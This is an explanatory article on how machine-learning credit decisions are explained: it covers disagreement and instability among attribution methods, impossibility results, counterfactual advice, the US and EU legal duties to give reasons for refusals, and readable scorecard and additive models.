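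Practitioners do not seem to choose between methods on this basis. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for COMPAS cases and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. The paper's headline figure is that 86% of responses revealed an arbitrary rule or no idea how to resolve disagreements, but this is based on the answers of 14 people. Still, it is dangerous for a validator to choose by intuition, because if a model has learned something absurd, the explanation that reveals it will look wrong and the validator may discard it.

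*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Banks would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but the linear example suggests that agreement is a doubtful goal, because the gradient and SHAP should differ there. Methods that agree can also all be wrong.

### Similar applicants with different explanations

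In an early study of stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how far an explanation can change when a case changes slightly. For a case *x* with explanation *E*(*x*), they searched the nearby cases *x′* for the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

This is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the inputs. If this ratio is large, some very similar case gets a very different explanation.

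Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained random forests on several standard data sets and applied LIME and SHAP to a random sample of test cases. They also compared a linear classifier with a neural network on artificial data with two inputs. Both methods gave stable explanations for the linear classifier, but their explanations for the neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. In another test, an almost invisible change to a photograph moved the model's confidence from 73.08% to 73.07% but greatly changed the explanation a gradient method produced. They concluded that most methods were not robust, and that methods that alter inputs, like LIME and SHAP, were less stable than gradient methods.

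The experiments do not show how often this would affect a bank's customers, because the researchers looked for the worst neighbour of each case rather than a typical one. They also concede that no single value of the ratio is ideal. The formula allows the two cases to have different scores, which can happen even when they are close neighbours because a random forest's output can jump when an input crosses a threshold.

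Even a faithful explanation must sometimes change sharply between similar applicants. Suppose a model refuses everyone who earns less than £20,000, and refuses higher earners if their debts exceed £10,000. Two applicants with debts of £12,000 earn £19,990 and £20,010. The model refuses the first for her income and the second for her debts, so giving both the same reason would be stable but false. Smoothing has the same drawback, because it averages over similar applicants and can hide the reason a particular applicant was refused.

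Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains if the aim is to understand the phenomenon behind the data, but not if the aim is to trace an output back to its inputs, as in debugging. A refused customer's question is closer to debugging. If the bank's model treats her differently from someone almost identical, she needs to know, and a validator should ask whether the model ought to have a threshold that separates them.

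LIME can also give the same applicant different explanations on different runs, because it generates its artificial applications at random. A bank can reduce this noise by generating more artificial applications.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The loan-size and repayment models were an extreme case, since they gave every real applicant the same score for opposite reasons. In a less contrived example, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest to predict whether diabetes would progress, with accuracies of 71% and 74%. The models made the same prediction 94% of the time, but even then their SHAP explanations could be quite different.

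They ran a similar test of counterfactual explanations on German Credit, using gradient boosting with 76% accuracy and logistic regression with 74%. For a typical applicant on whom the models agreed, fewer than half of the changes that would have reversed the first model's decision also reversed the second's, so most of the advice based on the first model would have been wrong if the bank had chosen the second.

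Each explanation may have described its own model correctly, so these results do not show that the explanations were unfaithful. But even faithful explanations can cause confusion when a bank retrains a model. A bank that regularly updates its fraud model may get different explanations for blocking the same kind of payment after an update, with no change in accuracy.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint published in May 2026, presents a general proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof needs only what statisticians call the Rashomon property, which here means that equally good models can differ in which input matters more. A faithful ranking must put loan size first for one of the loan models and the repayment first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it can remain faithful only by leaving the two inputs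 unranked, which makes it incomplete.

The same preprint also estimates how unevenly attributions can be split between two inputs with correlation ρ. For gradient boosting, it derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two attributions, then adjusts the formula to fit experiments. The unadjusted ratio is 1.04 at a correlation of 0.2 and 5.3 at 0.9. For a Lasso, which tends to drop one of the two inputs, the ratio is infinite. Software has checked the proofs, so errors of logic are unlikely, but a particular bank's data may not satisfy the assumptions.

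A sensible approach is for a validator to train several models of similar accuracy, rank one input above another only if nearly all the models agree, and otherwise report a tie. But this ranking describes the models as a group, rather than the one that refused the applicant.

### What an attribution leaves out

Suppose that SHAP attributes −60 points to an applicant's card debt. She would naturally infer that paying off some of the debt would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that she cannot rely on this. Their result covers attribution methods with two properties:

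- The method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.
- The method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties. With any method that has them, a user who sees only the attributions cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when predicting how the output responds to changes in an input. This includes predicting whether raising the input would raise or lower the score, and whether the model is sensitive to the input at all.

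A SHAP attribution does not show how a score would respond to a small change in an input, even when the model has only one input. Suppose that input is card debt, the average score is 600 and the applicant scores 540. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference, so card debt receives −60. SHAP gives this value both for a model that raises her score with every repayment and for one that lowers it when her debt falls slightly, because it compares her with the average applicant, which does not show how the model behaves near her current level of debt.

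The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value, that some of the comparison cases lie outside the range she is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine many straight-line pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Gradient-boosted trees produce steps instead of sloping lines, so the theorem doesn't obviously cover them as stated, although the one-input example applies to them too.

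When Bilodeau and colleagues compare a way of reading attributions to "random guessing", they judge it by its worst performance over all the models in question. The applicant therefore has no guarantee that SHAP points in the right direction, but it might still do so for most models that banks use. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance, in theory and on eight standard data sets, and found that complete and linear methods could fail there as well.

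The bank can still work out the effect of a repayment in several ways. If the model is linear, the −60 points and the applicant's distance from the average debt are enough. For tiny changes, the gradient gives the answer. For larger ones, the bank can run the model again with her debt reduced by £500, £1,000 and so on, and read off the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct querying once someone has defined the question precisely. It is exact and takes little compute, though the bank still has to decide whether correlated inputs, such as her monthly repayments, should change as well.

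*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, showing that scores for single inputs can fail even for extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for scores for groups of inputs, which supports the grouping that Cickovic and Serafino favour. *Sum-of-Parts* criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, but overlooks their suggestion to query the model.

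### Explanations as evidence in a dispute

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants to understand the model, from adversarial ones, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. A developer looking for errors is in a cooperative setting. A bank and an applicant who believes that it discriminated against her are in an adversarial one. Their argument about the second setting runs roughly as follows:

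1. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and any data it uses for comparison.
2. Several of these choices are technically defensible, and no ground truth singles one out.
3. Different choices give different reasons for the same refusal.
4. The bank has an interest in giving reasons that are hard to contest.

The explanation is weak evidence that the refusal was sound, because a bank could probably have produced an equally convincing explanation for an unsound refusal.

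The first premise is plainly true under present practice, and the third has good support. In addition to the experiments above, Bordt and colleagues found that each person in German Credit had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. That count doesn't show how many amounted to different advice, but even a few can matter. *Explaining Explainability*, a white paper on credit scoring by Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), describes a hypothetical applicant with a score of 640 who needs 700. He could reach it by raising his income from 40,000 to 60,000 or by cutting his use of available credit from 85% to 30%. Both explanations are true, and the bank decides which one he sees.

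Explanations also depend on the comparison data. In an artificial example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues calculated one person's SHAP attributions against her own group and then against everyone, and the attribution moved almost entirely from one input to another. Bauer and colleagues discuss an applicant who scores 720 when the average is 650, and warn that using other comparison data could change how the 70 points are divided. The total can change too, since she scores only 20 points above a group that averages 700.

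The second premise is more open to challenge. Some choices look equally defensible only because nobody has stated which question the explanation should answer. "Why did I score below the average applicant?" and "What would have got me the loan?" have different answers, and a bank that answers one when the customer asked the other has made a mistake. Stating the question narrows the choice but doesn't remove it, because the second question alone can have many correct answers.

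The fourth premise can hold even when a bank is honest. A bank acting in bad faith can make the explanations of a discriminatory model look harmless, but an honest bank may also prefer the explanation that sounds most reasonable. The same conflict can occur inside a bank when a developer who wants approval for a model selects the explanations that the validator sees. Explanations that count against the bank are therefore stronger evidence than those that favor it. If the bank's own explanation shows that postal code drove the refusal, that is strong evidence against the bank because it had good reason to present something else.

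A supervisor could fix the method in advance, for example by requiring every lender to use interventional SHAP with all of last year's applicants as the comparison group. Bordt and colleagues accept that good default settings are sometimes possible, but object that the bank would still choose among equally accurate models, and that an examiner could hardly call any of them inappropriate. They are right, but the rule would still stop a bank from picking the most convenient explanation for each dispute, because the bank uses the same model for thousands of applicants. Applicants could also compare their explanations with one another. The rule would not remove SHAP's other limits, such as its inability to show whether a repayment would help an applicant.

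Another reply is that supervisors can examine the model itself. Bordt and colleagues agree and conclude that this makes the bank's explanations useless. An examiner who can submit test applications can look for discrimination directly, using data she chooses. With the source code and training data, she can also check that the bank implemented its explanation method properly, but she still can't establish that an explanation is the correct one.

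An examiner can't test every possible application, since twenty inputs with ten possible values each allow 10²⁰ of them. Attributions can help her decide where to look, particularly if she calculates them herself, so calling them "useless" goes too far. Bordt and colleagues concede that an examiner's tests might resemble explanation methods, but stress that she, not the bank, should design and run them. So their objection is mainly to the bank's control over the explanation.

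A supervisor's examination also does little for an individual applicant, who cannot query the model and may never hear the results. Bauer and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies produce the explanations. The party with an interest in the outcome would then no longer choose the method. The intermediary would still have to choose among defensible explanations, and would need enough access to the model to test whether the one it gives is faithful.

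## Reasons given to customers who are refused

Lenders in the United States and the European Union are legally required to explain refusals. US law requires a few specific reasons, while EU law requires an account of how the system used the applicant's data. Neither prescribes a technique, so a bank with a machine-learning model has to turn attribution scores or counterfactuals into an explanation that meets the legal requirement.

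### Specific reasons under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements it through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give her specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and saying that she missed the qualifying score or failed the bank's internal standards is not enough.

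Under the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is obscure (the example is "age of automobile"). The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short. With an old-fashioned scorecard, she could usually guess whether a factor was too high or too low. A machine-learning model might lower her score for either very low or very high card use, and then "card use" doesn't tell her whether to use her card more or less.

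Another comment covers lenders that combine a model with human judgement. If the model refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from the model. If she passes the model but an employee refuses her, the reasons must come from the employee's review. If a borderline score led to that review, the reasons must come from both the model and the review. The loan officer in the earlier example, who recorded high debts as the reason for the model's refusal, would therefore break this rule.

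The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind a credit score they used, listed in order of their effect on the score (Federal Register, 2024). Sending this list does not satisfy ECOA, because the factors that lowered a credit bureau's score may differ from the bank's reasons for refusing.

The CFPB issued two circulars on the reasons lenders must give when they use machine learning to refuse credit, but withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it told them that they could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons did not accurately identify the real ones (CFPB, 2023).

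The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day. In a passage quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) tells consumer lawyers how they can still use the documents in court. The regulation and its commentary still require lenders to give refused applicants accurate and specific reasons, with no exception for complex models. But lenders no longer have a federal regulator's assurance that it reads the rules this way.

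A change to Regulation B in 2026 may matter more. Under the old "effects test", a neutral lending criterion could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the CFPB has removed this test. A neutral criterion now breaches the rule only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. Lenders must still give reasons, but a reason code is now weaker evidence of discrimination under ECOA, because it can show that an applicant's address counted against her without showing what the bank intended. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which welcomes the rule, notes that it took effect on 21 July 2026 and leaves the Fair Housing Act and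 state laws unchanged, so claims based on effects remain possible for mortgages.

Some states require more. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions about customers, show people all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A full list of data makes errors easier to find than four reason codes do, but it makes it harder to tell which item decided the outcome, because that item may be one line among hundreds.

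### An account of the logic under EU law

In the EU, the duty to give reasons comes from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and it entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have established much of what these rules mean for credit decisions.

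The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay and passes the scores to banks. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would owe no explanation, and the bank could hardly explain a score it had not calculated. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU closed this gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". By the same reasoning, a bank probably can't escape the duty to explain by having an employee sign refusals that nearly always follow the model.

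In the second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the explanation appears to have been plainly unfaithful. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later sent her a score and told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the CJEU, the Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false. The score showed very good credit standing, yet the company's profiling had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

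An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the customer's data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the answer. The CJEU's standard is less mathematical. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. It "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

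Bauer and colleagues infer that the Court had counterfactual explanations in mind. That goes a little too far, because the Court's wording permits them as one way to explain a decision but does not require them. A customer given only a counterfactual about income would also not learn which other data the company had used.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Bauer and colleagues point out that this works badly in Germany, because customers there have to enforce their right to an explanation in civil courts, where confidentiality orders bind outsiders but not the opposing party. They report that SCHUFA has responded by using only logistic regression and gradient boosting, offering consumers simplified explanations in an app, and giving full details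 only to data protection authorities.

A regional court in Bayreuth has been more specific than the CJEU. It ordered a credit bureau to disclose the weight of each item of data and what the score would have been without it. However, the score without an item depends on what replaces it. With the earlier model that uses only loan size, the score would not change if the missing loan size were replaced with values from applicants with the same repayment. This would suggest that loan size made no difference, even though it is the only input the model uses.

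Filling in the missing values also requires data about other people. Under the GDPR, companies may use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one it was collected for, and Bauer and colleagues warn that using old training data to explain new decisions could breach this rule. Neither the Bayreuth court nor the CJEU addressed this conflict when ordering the explanations, and both seem to have assumed that the use is lawful.

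Two newer and broader laws each include a right to an explanation. The Consumer Credit Directive gives applicants the right to have a person at the lender clearly explain an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. Applicants can also give their own view and ask for a review. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is high-risk under the Act, but fraud detection is not, so Article 86 does not help a customer whose card payment the bank has blocked. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems like credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little effect on lending before then.

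### From attribution scores to reason codes

The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a reference group and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. The group can be all applicants, or applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to either of these.

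With a machine-learning model, a bank can follow the same idea:

1. It chooses a reference group and calculates each input's attribution relative to that group, for instance with SHAP.
2. It adds up the attributions of inputs that belong to the same reason category, such as "credit history".
3. It drops the categories that raised the score and ranks the others by how much they lowered it.
4. It prints a standard phrase for each of the top categories, usually no more than four.

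The main reason given for a refusal can depend on the reference group, the group with which the applicant is compared. Suppose a lender's model adds up points for four factors and the pass mark is 600. An applicant scores 560. The table shows the average points of three groups, with her gap from each average in brackets.

| Factor | Her points | All applicants | Approved applicants | Applicants who just passed |
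| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment record | 180 | 215 (−35) | 225 (−45) | 195 (−15) |
| Debts | 120 | 145 (−25) | 180 (−60) | 140 (−20) |
| Length of credit history | 110 | 120 (−10) | 130 (−20) | 135 (−25) |
| Income | 150 | 140 (+10) | 150 (0) | 135 (+15) |
| Total | 560 | 620 (−60) | 685 (−125) | 605 (−45) |

Compared with the average applicant, her main problem is her payment record. Compared with the average approved applicant, it is her debts, and compared with applicants who just passed, it is her short credit history. The two methods in the commentary rank these three reasons in opposite orders. SHAP can't determine which reason is the main one, because for a model that adds up points, interventional SHAP gives exactly the gaps in brackets for whichever comparison group the bank chooses.

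In this example, her letter would list the same three factors whichever group the bank compared her with. In a model with dozens of inputs, the choice of group would also affect which reasons ranked in the top four. I think applicants who just passed are the best comparison for a refusal letter, because she needs 40 more points, not 125. The average over all applicants includes people the bank refused, so a weakness that most applicants share can disappear from the reasons. The average approved applicant is not one of the two comparisons in the commentary, and a bank that uses it would have to show that the results are substantially similar.

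SHAP explanations can also hide how inputs interact. One model might deduct 80 points only if an applicant has both irregular income and a card balance near the limit, while another deducts 80 points if she has either problem and no more if she has both. For an applicant with both problems, compared with applicants who have neither, SHAP attributes −40 points to each problem under either model. Her refusal letter would therefore be the same, even though fixing one problem would regain all 80 points under the first model and none under the second.

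The commentary's methods require each factor to have its own score, but factors don't have separate scores when inputs interact. A bank therefore has no direct way to check whether its SHAP-based reasons are "substantially similar" to those the commentary's methods would produce.

Merging inputs into categories can change the ranking too. Suppose three inputs about card use have attributions of −12, −10 and −9, and missed payments have −20. Missed payments rank first if the bank ranks the inputs before assigning phrases, but card use ranks first, with −31, if the bank adds up the inputs in each category before ranking. Adding up can also remove a principal reason from the letter. If a recent default at −25 and a long credit history at +25 both belong to a category called "credit history", they cancel out and the default doesn't appear. A bank can avoid this by adding up only the negative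 attributions, or by giving serious events their own category.

The last step can lose accuracy because the standard phrases may be older than the model. If a model lowers a customer's score for frequent cash withdrawals just before payday, the nearest phrase on an old list might be about income. Circular 2023-03 addressed this practice, and the commentary still rules it out because the reasons must describe the factors actually scored.

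### How banks compute counterfactuals

A counterfactual avoids some of these problems because the bank can check it by running the model. To find one, software looks for an altered application *x′* that passes and stays close to the real application *x*. One common way is to minimise

$$\max\bigl(0,\; c - f(x')\bigr) + \lambda \sum_i \frac{|x'_i - x_i|}{s_i}$$

The first term is how far the altered application's score *f*(*x′*) falls short of the pass mark *c*. The second is the total size of the changes, each scaled by *s_i*, the usual spread of input *i* among applicants, so that pounds and years are comparable. λ sets how heavily the changes count. The software changes the inputs a little at a time, runs the model again, and keeps changes that reduce the sum. If the result still falls short of the pass mark, the software lowers λ and tries again.

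DiCE, a widely used program that Bauer and colleagues describe, searches for several counterfactuals at once and favors ones that differ from one another, which gives the applicant a choice. In principle, the bank can freeze inputs that she can't change, such as her age, or let them move in only one direction.

Suppose a score starts at 550 and gains 2 points for every £1,000 of income and 5 for every year of credit history. It loses 1 point for every percentage point of the card limit in use and 30 for a missed payment. The pass mark is 550. An applicant who earns £30,000, uses 80% of her limit, has four years of history and once missed a payment scores 520. Each of these changes would bring her to exactly 550:

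| Change | Can she make it? |
| --- | --- |
| Income rises to £45,000 | Probably not soon |
| Card use falls to 50% of her limit | Yes, if she can repay that much |
| Credit history lengthens to ten years | Only by waiting six years |
| No missed payment on file | Only if the record is wrong |
| Income rises to £35,000 and card use falls to 60% | Possibly |

All five explanations of the refusal are true. The one about the missed payment is useless as advice, but it helps if she wants to contest the decision because it identifies the record to check. Choosing the "smallest" change still leaves the bank discretion, because each change is measured against the spread of values among applicants. If incomes have a spread of £20,000 and card use a spread of 25 points, the pay rise measures 0.75 and the card repayment 1.2, so the software selects the pay rise. With an income spread of £10,000, the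 pay rise measures 1.5 and the software selects the repayment. The result therefore depends on the choice of comparison data, even though counterfactuals are supposed to be about her own application.

The advice can also become outdated. Suppose she takes a year to bring her card use down to 50%, which also gives her a fifth year of credit history. The old model would now score her at 555 and approve her, but the bank has since retrained it. The new model starts at 510 and deducts only half a point for each percentage point of card use. Both models score her original application at 520, so her refusal would not have revealed the difference. The new model now scores her at only 540, and the bank refuses her again.

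The counterfactual still correctly explains the first refusal, since it describes what the old model would have done, but it was false as a prediction. A bank could make it reliable by agreeing, for a fixed period, to approve the applicant if she makes the stated change and nothing else in her file gets worse, much as lenders hold a mortgage offer open. The cost is that the bank would sometimes lend to people its new model would refuse, but it would also have a good reason to avoid giving careless advice.

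### Do the explanations help?

One of the best-known tests of these tools on consumer credit dates from 2022, when FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and the Stanford researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess evaluated tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source methods. Among other things, they tested whether the tools identified the inputs that drove a model's predictions for refused applicants. Some did so reliably, but no tool was best at everything, and the results depended on how analysts used them. This is decent evidence that a careful lender can find real drivers of a refusal, but weaker evidence that a lender using a tool's default settings will do so.

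An explanation can also identify a factor that drove a refusal without helping the applicant. In an experiment by Bordt and colleagues on German loan data, most of the advice from one model failed on another, which suggests that advice may stop working when a bank retrains its model. But they tested the advice on models and did not follow any applicants. Bauer and colleagues describe mixed results from studies of people working with AI and its explanations, and most of that research is about users of predictions, such as employees, not people a bank has refused.

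A direct test would randomly assign refused applicants to receive ordinary reason codes, counterfactuals or both, then record who reapplied, who was approved and who repaid. Repayment matters because an applicant can raise her score without becoming a safer borrower, for instance by moving a card balance to a lender that does not report to the credit bureau. Bauer and colleagues expect people with more financial knowledge to be better at this, while others may misunderstand the explanation or give up on credit. If they are right, better explanations could raise the average approval rate but widen the gap in approvals between the two groups.

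### Explanations as a public good

Bauer and colleagues propose treating explanations as a public good. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid for it. Markets tend to provide too little of them. An explanation of one refusal mainly benefits one applicant, but what it reveals about the model can also help other applicants, consumer groups and rival lenders. Bauer and colleagues observe that whatever a scoring company tells a customer is unlikely to stay confidential for long. The company pays for the explanation but gets little of the benefit, so it has reason to do only the legal minimum.

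Bauer and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary that would hold copies of scoring models and training data. It would give applicants a report combining attributions with counterfactuals, and give supervisors reports on each model as a whole, including its performance for different demographic groups. Experts would review difficult cases. A public agency in this role could have the legal power to compel banks to hand over their models, but it might be slow and short of expertise. A private company paid by the banks would have a conflict of interest, which Bauer and colleagues would try to control with audit standards, regulatory oversight and compulsory rotation.

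The proposed expert body would help most with questions that courts are poorly equipped to judge, such as whether a set of attributions adequately explains the "logic involved". It could assess this without showing the model to the customer. It could also compare the reasons that different banks give to similar applicants, which no single bank can do.

Bauer and colleagues raise several serious practical objections. The intermediary would hold the models and personal data of many lenders in one place, so a security breach would be very damaging. It would not be independent if it merely followed a bank's instructions, but sharing legal responsibility for the data would give it many more duties. A bank would still owe customers its own explanation under the GDPR, and could be liable if the intermediary's differed. I think this last point favours the proposal, because a second explanation from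 someone with no stake in the refusal would give customers a check they now lack.

The sample report in the proposal attributes a refusal to low income and past missed payments, then says that saving another $1,000 would probably have led to approval. Both statements could be true of the same model, but the advice has no visible connection with the reasons, and a customer might reasonably conclude that one of them is wrong. Even an independent intermediary would need to explain that the reasons are factors that contributed to the refusal, while the advice describes a change that would probably have reversed it.

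Bauer and colleagues recommend starting with pilot programmes and judging them by how quickly reports arrive, how many disputes they resolve, how much non-compliance they uncover and how satisfied users are. These measures don't show whether the advice works. Satisfaction is an especially poor guide because a clear but unfaithful explanation may please people more than an accurate one full of qualifications. The intermediary would hold successive versions of each model, so it could measure how often applicants who followed its advice would have passed when they reapplied, and publish the results for every lender.

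## Models simple enough to read directly

Even an independent intermediary would have to explain models that nobody can read. A bank can avoid this problem by using a model that people can follow, which then serves as its own explanation.

### From points to curves

The traditional readable model in lending is the scorecard, which adds up points for facts about an applicant. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) fitted one to Give Me Some Credit, a public data set of 150,000 borrowers. The scorecard estimates the risk that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. The last column shows the scorecard applied to an applicant aged 40 who uses 80% of her card limit, has five loans and credit lines but no mortgage, and once paid 30 days late.

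| Fact | Points | Her points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 52 or over | −2 | 0 |
| Card use | 1 for every 10% of the limit | 8 |
| Eight or more open loans and credit lines | 1 | 0 |
| A mortgage or other property loan | −1 | 0 |
| Any past payment 30 days late or more | 9 | 9 |
| Total | | 17 |

A total of 15 to 17 points means a risk of 26.8%. If the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%, she needs 9 points or fewer. She can work out for herself that she would pass if the late payment were an error, or if she paid her cards down to almost nothing. The scorecard is just as open to criticism. Anyone can ask whether the bank should favour people over 52, or why the risk jumps from 2.8% at 9 points to 14.0% at 10. (The 2.8% is an average over everyone with 9 points or fewer, most of whom are probably safer than someone with exactly 9.)

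Banks more often build scorecards with logistic regression, after dividing each input into ranges. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, give the usual formula for the value of range *k*, called its weight of evidence:

$$\text{WoE}_k = \ln\frac{g_k/G}{b_k/B}$$

Here $g_k$ and $b_k$ are the numbers of borrowers in the range who repaid and who defaulted, and *G* and *B* are the totals. If a range of card use contains 10% of those who repaid and 20% of those who defaulted, its weight of evidence is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The regression then fits one multiplier for each input and adds up the products.

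A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of default, where *p* is the probability of default. $\beta_0$ is a starting value, $f_j$ is the curve for input *j*, and $f_{jk}$ is an optional correction for a pair of inputs. Suppose the starting value is −2 and an applicant's card use adds 0.9, her late payment adds 0.8 and her income subtracts 0.1. The sum is −0.4, which corresponds to a default probability of 40%.

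The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces to Microsoft Research, learns these curves from data. As *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) explains, the software fits a small decision tree to the model's remaining errors using a single input, adds a fraction of the tree to the model, and moves on to the next input. After as many as ten thousand iterations, it adds up the trees for each input to produce that input's curve. The bank can plot these curves, which are exactly what the model uses to calculate a score.

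A monotonic constraint is a weaker form of readability. It allows the output to move in only one direction as an input rises. In the example from *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a higher debt-to-income ratio can never lower the predicted risk. A gradient boosting model with this constraint is still too complicated to read. Unlike SHAP, though, the constraint guarantees that a refused applicant's predicted risk will not rise if she reduces her debt and nothing else changes.

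### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She begins with the premise that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model in every case would be an equivalent model, and the bank could use it instead. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it is wrong for 10% of applicants, an applicant can't tell whether she is one of them.

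This is true of explanations that imitate a model, as LIME does near one case, but not of all explanations. "You would have passed with an income of £45,000" can be exactly true without imitating anything. Short explanations do always leave something out, as Rudin also notes, and she suggests calling many of them "summaries of predictions".

Rudin also argues that readable models are usually about as accurate as complicated ones when the data are tables of meaningful inputs. She bases this partly on the Rashomon property, the idea that if enough different models are about equally good, some are probably simple. The variety that makes explanations of black boxes unstable would then also give a bank a good chance of finding a model it can read directly. She presents this as a reason to expect that readable models exist, not as proof, and concedes that they may be hard to find.

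She also thinks that comparisons on a fixed data set undervalue readability. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin's evidence from lending is a 2018 competition held by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well as black boxes, and that an additive model won one of the prizes. She was on the team that built that model, so she is not a neutral source.

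Her last premise is that in high-stakes decisions, avoiding a flawed or needlessly complicated model is worth the work of building a readable one. She concedes that this work can be considerable, because finding the best scorecard is a hard computational problem and many organisations have no analysts trained to do it.

Rudin concludes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. She also offers a weaker rule that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule looks more practical for banks because it gives validators a comparison they can check and does not require a supervisor to know in advance whether a good readable model exists.

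### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin's stronger rule does not cover cases where the black box is more accurate. In those cases, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, with safeguards in place. Accuracy also matters to applicants, because a lender with a less accurate model will turn away more people who would have repaid.

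Most comparisons use the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

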